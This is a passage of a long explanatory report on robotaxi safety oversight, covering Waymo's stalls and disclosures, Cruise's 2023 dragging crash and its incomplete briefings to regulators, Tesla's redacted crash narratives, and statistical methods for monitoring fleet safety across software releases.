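An administrative law judge at the Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how many times its cars had stopped, how long the stops lasted, what caused them and whether passengers were on board. Waymo replied in writing with the number of stops and their cause, but did not say how long they lasted. It answered the question about passengers by describing how passengers in general can leave a car.

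Waymo treated the number as confidential at the commission's conference on 9 January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company did admit there to a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. When Waymo released the total three weeks later, it reserved the right to keep the same kind of data confidential in its quarterly reports. So the commission already has a measure that covers these stops, but the public can't rely on seeing it.

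The DMV's quarterly reports on "immobilizations" would miss more than 96% of these stops, because they leave out cars that eventually drive off by themselves. The form's fields are much better than its definition of an immobilization. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must report how many minutes the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at once. The DMV could fix most of the problem by requiring the same form for every stop of two minutes or more.

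Since 1 July 2026, companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. This would have spared a dispatcher 53 minutes on hold, but a prompt answer doesn't by itself get a car moved. SFCTA reports that Waymo also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in remote-assistance requests. The city's backup for reaching Waymo therefore failed for the same reason as the cars. A company that meets the 30-second rule on a normal day could still break it in a blackout.

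### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. At the hearing it described more training for hotline staff, a system for prioritising problems and better staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added.

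Reducing requests is probably the best of these changes. In the invented example, waits grow without limit at 15 requests a minute. Halving the surge to 7.5 would cut the average wait to about seven seconds with no extra staff. The company would otherwise have to keep many more people on call for an event that might happen once a year.

Marking an area as blacked out creates a new input shared by every car there. If someone marks the wrong area, all the cars in it become more likely to cross intersections without requesting confirmation, so Waymo should log each marking and who made it, as it should for closed roads.

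Waymo has not said what a car now does if its request for help goes unanswered. Smith argues that a system may not qualify as level 4, the industry's category for vehicles that need no human to take over, if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. A car could instead wait a set time, then cross as it would at any four-way stop, or move to the kerb if it still cannot establish that crossing is safe. Both options have risks, but neither depends on how many other cars are requesting help.

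Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its rulemaking. The delayed ambulance makes this hard to accept. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the March hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support operation was adequate day to day but not in a disaster.

### The Fourth of July and Wuhan

The next mass stoppage in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos stalled in the gridlock after a fireworks show. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. The stoppage had nothing to do with traffic lights, and blackout alerts were no use. The cars shared a different weakness, since a jam that traps many electric cars for hours drains all their batteries at about the same time, and a car with no charge then prolongs the jam.

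Later that month, Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough" and asked that companies prove they are ready for large crowds before deployment (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require companies to give emergency services a response plan and run a 24-hour hotline for officials (KQED, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

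A more abrupt failure happened in China on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters reported that at least 100 cars were affected, that nobody was hurt and that police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation. Gioino (2026) writes in Fortune that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

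The police description suggests a fault in something the cars shared, rather than a queue that built up over an evening. If so, a record of requests for help would show the effects in Wuhan but not the cause, and investigators would need logs from Baidu's central computers and of their communications with the cars.

The Chinese government responded far more strongly than California had. It suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. That seems harsh on companies whose cars had not stopped, but regulators may have been unable to tell whether those fleets had a similar weakness.

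California could let companies keep expanding but require them to test how their fleets would cope in an emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out mobile networks along with the traffic lights, leaving remote assistants unable to help. The state could ask Waymo to simulate its whole San Francisco fleet with a third of the traffic lights dark and no connection to staff, and to report how many cars were still blocking a lane after half an hour.

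## Cruise, October 2023: complete logs and an incomplete account

Investigators of Waymo's fleet depend on records that Waymo keeps. In 2023 the same was true of Cruise, a robotaxi company about 80% owned by General Motors (GM). Regulators left Cruise's first briefings about a crash without learning the most important fact about it.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

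Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to explain what the car did and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company told regulators. Cruise published both reports in one filing with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

### Why the car stopped and then moved again

Exponent reconstructed the collision from the car's logs. The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman.

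| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The ADS detects the woman and correctly classifies her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering because something is occupying the road ahead |
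| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the ADS records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The ADS detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The ADS's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact had occurred, which the software worked out from the object's last tracked position. Just before contact, the lidars detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It rated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

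The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map also mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS searched for another place to stop. With either the right impact location or the right map, the car would probably have stayed where it was. An investigator who examined only the software release would have missed that the map contributed.

The car stopped the second time because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The stop was not a response to the woman. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the ADS detected them only briefly and never classified them.

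Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, treats this as a reason to look for "functional insufficiencies", where the parts work as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. He argues that the car should have needed permission from remote assistance before moving again. The remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

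Exponent and Koopman disagree more about the first impact. Exponent concluded that it might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented it. A car that braked when the Nissan hit her would have braked two seconds earlier than necessary. Exponent's claim that most human drivers would also have hit her is more plausible, since drivers typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

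Koopman also criticises the car's earlier driving. While the woman was walking across its lane, the car sped up by 8 mph because it predicted she would have left the lane before it arrived. He points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care for someone in a crosswalk.

The public can't check every part of this dispute because Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis, including the hardware and software versions the car was running.

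### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Some people working for Cruise saw signs of the dragging almost immediately. According to notes from a later interview, one remote assistant saw the woman flung onto the hood and could see and hear the bumps. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood behind the car. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's leaders learned of the dragging that night.

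A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the whole event. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system sent no alert until it had processed the rest of the car's data, and employees got a link only at 6:28. By then, an engineering director had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and had posted this at 3:45 in a channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed.

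Cruise was preoccupied with news reports that blamed its car and left out the Nissan, and it was right to correct them. But its staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior managers knew by then that it had moved again.

Engineers and safety staff also asked that day whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided there was not enough data to justify this. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

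### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise planned to play the full video at each briefing, and its staff did not intend to mention the dragging unless someone asked.

| Agency | First briefing, 3 October | When it received the full video | What Cruise wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed before showing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | No mention on 3 or 10 October; included on 3 November |
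| California DMV | Accounts differ on what the video showed; nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | 13 October | An executive's email on 3 October left it out |
| Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that did not mention it | 19 October | The pullover, but not the dragging |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and officials asked about the movement | Cruise showed it on 3 October | No written account described |

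At the NHTSA briefing, the engineer showing the video had a poor internet connection. According to at least two people present, he paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. An official asked whether the car's sensors could detect that the woman was trapped, and he answered yes. Given Exponent's later findings, that answer was badly misleading. A company lawyer had called the second movement the "biggest issue" while preparing for the briefing, but nobody raised it there.

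NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, Cruise filed its required crash report, which described the collision but left out the dragging. The paralegal who wrote the report said he hadn't known about it. A supervising lawyer who did know suggested changes to the draft but did not add the dragging.

Nobody has established what the DMV saw. The department said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered playing the full video, with glitches, and a forensic search of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. When Cruise showed a six-camera version ten days later, an official asked where the nine-camera view was, so the DMV may well have seen part of the full video. Cruise had no reliable record of what it had played to the DMV, although the car's log gives the start of braking to a hundredth of a second.

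The city meeting shows that Cruise's method could work. With a good connection and as many as six viewings, officials noticed the car moving with the woman underneath. But the method depended on officials noticing the movement themselves, and Cruise did not follow up with the other agencies to make sure they had.

Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. One witness told the firm that a colleague had felt "kind of lucky" that the DMV didn't ask. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's.

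### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 on two separate grounds. It found that the car's behaviour raised concerns about the rest of the fleet, and that Cruise's omission had hindered the DMV's oversight. The first ground would have remained even if Cruise had disclosed everything on 3 October.

But the poor disclosure also affected safety. Cruise kept running driverless cars in California for three weeks after engineers had raised the possibility of grounding them. For at least part of that time, the DMV did not know about the dragging, the fact it most needed to decide whether to stop the cars. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician.

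| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends the permits; within days Cruise pauses driverless operations everywhere |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software on 950 vehicles, and Vogt resigns |
| December 2023 | Cruise dismisses nine executives and lays off 24% of its workforce |
| June 2024 | The Public Utilities Commission approves a $112,500 penalty, up from Cruise's offer of $75,000 |
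| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announces a $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties for at least two years |
| 14 November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
| 10 December 2024 | GM says it will stop funding the robotaxi business |

NHTSA describes the recall as a repair to how the ADS behaved after a collision, so it did not address the company's own failure. The criminal case dealt with the false report. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge and eventually drop it if Cruise kept to the terms. Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient conclusion ten months earlier.

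The three fines totalled about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so losing the permits and the public's trust did far more damage than the fines. Fortune (2024) reports that GM, which had largely let Cruise run itself, replaced nearly all of Cruise's management. GM attributed the closure to growing competition and the cost of expanding, and it might eventually have closed the business even without the crash.

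### Would better access to the logs have helped?

Cruise had enough data to reconstruct the crash in detail, and it controlled who saw the data first. This suggests that regulators should have their own access. The case only partly supports that conclusion, because NHTSA had the full video 16 hours after the crash but did not tell Cruise until 12 October that it planned an investigation.

Faster access would have helped the DMV much more. If Cruise's system had sent the video to every regulator as soon as it was ready, the DMV would have had it nine hours before its briefing. The choice of clip and the engineer's internet connection would not have mattered, though someone at the DMV would still have had to watch the video. Anything more technical than video needs expert help, since even Exponent used Cruise's viewing software and frequently consulted Cruise's engineers.

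Preservation worked well for the car's footage, which Cruise's system automatically marked as high priority. Cruise did much worse at preserving what people knew. Quinn Emanuel did not learn until after the December layoffs about two remote assistants who had apparently seen important parts of the event. One refused an interview and the other did not reply. A preservation rule should therefore require companies to keep records of remote-assistance sessions, take witness statements promptly and keep a copy of whatever they show a regulator.

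Police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it back to its own facility in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. Independent custody would mainly protect against tampering, though, and neither report found that Cruise had altered the logs.

As a cheaper safeguard, the operator could send regulators a cryptographic hash of the crash recordings and logs within minutes of a crash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and an edited or trimmed file would produce a different code. The hash reveals nothing about the people filmed or the driving software, but a regulator could use it later to check that it had received the original.

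The usual objections apply very differently to the four measures.

| Measure | Privacy | Cost | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulator access | Serious if continuous, because the cars film everyone they pass; much smaller if limited to injury crashes | Agencies need staff and tools to read each company's data | Detections and planned paths could reveal how the software works |
| Automatic preservation | The company keeps images of injured people for longer | Low for crashes, high if it covers every near miss | Very few, as the data stay with the company |
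| Independent custody | Another organisation could leak the footage | Secure storage, and sometimes the loss of a car | The custodian could hold encrypted data, but someone else must control the key |
| Penalties for incomplete reports | Small, if a written account is enough | More legal checking, and perhaps slower reports | Weak, as a company can give the regulator a full account in confidence |

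Another weakness of penalties is that a regulator must discover an omission before it can punish it, which NHTSA could do because it had the video. Very large fines could also discourage companies from reporting early, when they are unsure of the facts. A reasonable rule would excuse mistakes that a company corrects promptly but punish it for omitting something it already knew. Under that rule, Cruise would have been punished for its first report.

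For crashes that injure someone, the best arrangement is probably to send a fixed set of data automatically to every agency that regulates the fleet. A senior employee would also sign a written account of events up to the car's final stop. The loss of privacy would be modest, since the data would cover only a minute or two around each crash.

California's current recorder rule would not guarantee a record of the dragging, because it sets no minimum recording time after an impact. All of the dragging happened in the nine seconds after the Cruise car hit the woman.

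### What Tesla withheld, and what is public now

Regulators may have a full account of a crash while the public has almost none. Until May 2026, Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narrative in every crash report about its robotaxis. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* says Tesla was the only driverless operator to do this. Tesla argued that competitors could use the published narratives to judge its progress, which would harm it financially.

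Tesla then withdrew the claims and released all 17 narratives, which cover crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026. In eight of them, another road user ran into the Tesla. In five, the ADS hit something fixed or parked, including a metal chain and an electricity pole. The other four were a collision with a dog, a punctured tyre that led to contact with a kerb, and two crashes while a remote operator was driving.

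Most of these accounts were less damaging than saying nothing. Because of Tesla's secrecy, outsiders could not tell a car that was hit while waiting at a red light from one that drove into something. The argument about competitors also looks weak, since Waymo and Zoox were already publishing their narratives.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. One car went up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both had a safety monitor behind the wheel. The public learned of the first crash about ten months late, after Senator Markey had begun asking companies about remote staff. By July, Electrek (2026) had counted 22 robotaxi reports and a third such crash, in Houston, for which Tesla listed the driver as remote.

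Tesla has continued to make at least some robotaxi narratives public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care. The narratives give outsiders a basic account of each crash, but Electrek's summaries of the original 17 include no software versions. Tesla can still ask NHTSA to keep future narratives confidential.

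Tesla is much more secretive about its driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, reports that Tesla still withholds the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area in virtually all of its nearly 4,000 crash reports. Lambert's team has been identifying fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city and time, with local news. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives.

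The details missing from an account can be the most important ones. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they were stationary. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Tesla had also redacted its data on a crash in which a car crossed a median and killed a man.

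The same problem extends to Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. On 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the vehicle met federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 Cybercabs. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information.

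## Measuring a fleet when its software and the traffic around it both change

Even complete crash narratives don't show how often a fleet crashes, because that also depends on how far it drives. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other American operators do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.)

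Waymo's safety record is very good, but its cars drove most of the miles in that record on older software, so the record provides little evidence about whether the current release has a new fault.

### Waymo's crash record to June 2026

Waymo's online safety hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the cars' crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals use the standard formula for counts of rare events and treat the human rates as exact.

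| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance, and they vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

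Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths, because it says its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

### Building the human benchmark

The human rates come from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense city streets have more crashes than suburbs. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national figure would be misleading.

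People fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

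The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A driverless fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. Using the number of human crashes instead would make Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high relative to the human rate.

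Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it leaves out a cyclist who falls while avoiding a Waymo.

### What outside researchers found

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that handled unreported crashes differently. The researchers took the federal crash reports for all driverless companies from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Excluding those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control left 736. The researchers then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called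 the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% lower rate (95% interval 60% to 75%). Their judgements were subjective, but they counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars.

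The study isn't fully independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's mileage, and two of its authors helped write a checklist for such studies together with Waymo researchers. Some of its results are still less favourable to Waymo. Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

Waymo's benchmark for how often people in San Francisco have injury crashes is more than five times the 1.27 per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap, and geography presumably explains most of the rest, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Measured against the IIHS figure, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be 47% lower than that of human drivers, rather than the 90% lower it is against Waymo's benchmark.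 Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but the choice of benchmark matters far more than the margin of error.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted insurance claims instead of police reports over about 25 million miles. According to Waymo's hub, there were 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

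*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human crashes. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include companies that keep theirs secret. The results agree with Waymo's finding that its cars do particularly well at avoiding crashes at intersections and crashes involving no other vehicle. But the mix doesn't show how often each type of crash happens. If a fleet goes from 40 rear-end crashes out of 100 to 40 out of 60 over the same mileage, the share of rear-end crashes rises from 40% to 67% even though they are no more frequent.

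Many Waymos are empty, so a common objection is that there are fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty seats can therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says this is the right comparison because it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison, but Waymo says there are no public data good enough to make one.

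Outside analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The local benchmark accounts for this in the five areas, but the results may not apply in new cities.

### How the average can stay good while the cars get worse

Waymo pools all its driverless miles across software releases, cities and operating limits. It argues that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety feature, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. It uses a separate review to decide whether each new release is safe. Pooling is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect, but it makes the average slow to reflect changes.

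The previous edition of Waymo's hub covered 220.6 million miles to the end of March 2026. The cars drove another 50.7 million miles from April to June, 19% of the new total. If their rate of injury crashes had doubled in those three months, the headline reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%.

The rate seems to have fallen. Subtracting one edition from the other gives 27 new injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. That is encouraging, though an apparent improvement this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The calculation also assumes that Waymo reclassified no older crashes. Quarterly results would be more useful for oversight than the running total, and Waymo could easily publish them.

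A new fault can also be dangerous without affecting the crash rate, in which case nobody could find it by counting crashes. Suppose a faulty release drives for six weeks at two million miles a week, the fleet's rate when NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025. Over those 12 million miles the fleet would have about eight injury crashes anyway. Suppose also that the fault makes the cars pass 100 school buses illegally, and that one illegal pass in 500 injures a child (both numbers are invented). The expected number of injured children is 0.2, so there is an 82% chance that no child is hurt.

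The closed freeway lanes of 2026 would be even harder to find this way, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways altogether.

### Too few miles to judge one release on deaths

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the four cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles on a single software release without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the release's rate was below this.

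The table compares that requirement with the miles a fleet can drive on one software release. The second column uses the April to June 2026 average of about 3.9 million miles a week in the five areas.

| | Two million miles a week | 3.9 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in six weeks | 12 million | 23.4 million |
| Upper limit on the fatal crash rate if there were none | 25 per 100 million miles | 13 per 100 million miles |
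| That limit compared with the human rate | 11 times higher | 6 times higher |
| Weeks needed to show a rate below the human one | 68 | 35 |
| Weeks needed to show a rate below half the human one | 136 | 70 |

Waymo's weekly rides have grown by about a quarter since February. If its mileage has grown in proportion from the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in March, the fleet now drives about five million a week. At that rate, a release would still need 27 weeks to accumulate enough miles, and Waymo would probably have issued several newer releases by then. Even six weeks is generous, because the August 2025 release took about four weeks just to reach the fleet.

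Serious injuries are more common, so they require fewer miles to measure. The rate for human drivers is 0.21 per million miles, so a release would need only about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it was below the human rate, which current releases can achieve. But Waymo's rate is already about a twentieth of the human one, so a new release could be several times more dangerous than its predecessor and still pass this test. Regulators should therefore compare each new release with the previous one as well as with human drivers.

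### Indicators that can change before anyone is hurt

To find faults sooner, a company has to count events more common than injuries. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the company claims that its cars wait for stopped school buses, the indicator could be the share of those buses that the cars pass illegally, with a limit set in advance. When the indicator exceeds the limit, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

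Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Engineers want to measure how often the car fails to detect such a person, but a car can't log someone it didn't detect. The researchers suggest using indirect signs, such as the perception model's uncertainty and the weather, which affects how well the model works.

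Some indicators suit a whole fleet. Each needs its own measure of exposure, and each can mislead.

| Indicator | Count it per | A rise could mean | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations | Encounter with the relevant sign, signal or bus | The software misreads a rule or gives it too little weight | The car may not log a violation if it never saw the sign |
| Hard braking | Mile, by type of road | The car notices hazards late, or other drivers cut in more | A car that fails to brake when it should lowers the count |
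| Near misses | Crossing, merge or junction | The car leaves less room for error | The result depends on where engineers set the threshold |
| Requests for help | Trip | The streets are more confusing, or the software is less certain | Overconfident software asks less often |

A near miss needs an exact definition. Engineers often use time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 10 metres from a cyclist and closing at 8 metres a second has a time to collision of 1.25 seconds, which counts as a near miss if the threshold is 1.5 seconds.

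The indicators should be read together. If engineers make the cars drive more boldly, requests for help and hard braking may both fall while near misses and violations rise. A company that reported only the first two measures could present a riskier fleet as an improvement.

Waymo knows how to do this kind of work. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes the statistical problems Waymo's researchers face when they evaluate a new driving system before release. SAE International's 2023 guidance recommends that companies use data from deployed fleets to check their original assumptions about risk. Outsiders see very little of the results of these evaluations and checks.

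### Comparing one release with the next

A change in where the cars drive can hide a change in how often they brake hard or how they behave around school buses.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets: miles | 4 million | 8 million |
| Quiet streets: events per 10,000 miles | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Busy streets: miles | 8 million | 4 million |
| Busy streets: events per 10,000 miles | 3.0 | 3.6 |
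| All streets: events per 10,000 miles | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The new release brakes hard 20% more often than the old one on both kinds of street, but the overall rate falls by 14% because the company has expanded into quieter areas. Engineers correct for this by applying the new release's rates to the old mix of streets. This gives 2.8 hard-braking events per 10,000 miles, 20% more than under the old release.

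Waymo's real mileage is shifting in a similar way. Phoenix, which has the lowest human injury rate of the five areas, supplied 37% of all miles up to March 2026 but only 23% of those added in the following three months.

A better method is to run both releases at the same time. Updates already reach the fleet gradually, so the company could choose at random which half of the cars in each city gets the new release first. Both halves would meet the same weather, roadworks and drivers. Suppose each half drives two million miles in a week, and the cars on the old release brake hard 400 times. If the rate were 20% higher on the new release, those cars would brake hard about 480 times, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

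Both halves of the fleet share the same remote assistants, so if cars with the new release make many more requests, cars with the old release will also wait longer for answers, and the comparison will miss some of the harm. The method also works poorly for rare events such as illegally passing a school bus, because one half of the fleet might need months to encounter enough school buses.

### Control charts and false alarms

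A control chart is a simple way to notice when something has changed. Engineers plot an indicator every week and mark how far it normally varies. For a count of independent events, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average. If a fleet usually brakes hard 400 times a week, the standard deviation is 20, and the usual limits, three standard deviations either side of the average, are 340 and 460. A weekly count outside these limits triggers an investigation, even if it is low, because a sudden drop could mean that the cars have stopped braking for something.

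In practice, the limits have to rise as mileage grows. They also have to be wider than the formula gives, because a rainstorm can cause hundreds of extra events at once.

The chart detects large changes quickly. If the true average jumped to 460, about half of all weeks would be above the upper limit, so the alarm would typically come within two weeks. If it rose only to 420, the alarm would take about 44 weeks on average. Engineers can detect small changes sooner with a cumulative chart, which adds up each week's excess. A typical design would detect the rise to 420 in about ten weeks.

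The same arithmetic shows why injury crashes are a poor warning signal. At last spring's mileage, Waymo's fleet would have about 16 in six weeks, with an upper limit of 28. If a release increased the rate by half, the count would exceed that limit less than one time in five.

Watching many indicators creates the opposite problem. With limits of three standard deviations, each chart gives a false alarm in about 0.27% of weeks. A company that tracks ten indicators in ten cities on two types of road has 200 charts. Even if nothing changed, it would get about 28 false alarms a year, and 42% of weeks would have at least one.

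Setting the limits at 3.7 standard deviations would cut the false alarms to about two a year, but the chance of catching that jump from 400 to 460 in its first week would fall from a half to about a quarter. It seems sensible to keep the tighter limits for hazards that could kill a child and accept the extra work, but to wait for a second bad week before acting on measures such as requests for help. The company should also record what it did about each alarm. Otherwise it could dismiss a real fault as one of the 28 false alarms it expected.

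Nobody has agreed on a standard method for measuring a fleet when its software and the traffic around it both change. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, say that monitoring should give an early indication when a deployed system responds in unexpected ways, including after a software update. The European project meant to develop the method runs until 2028.

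### When the human crash rate moves

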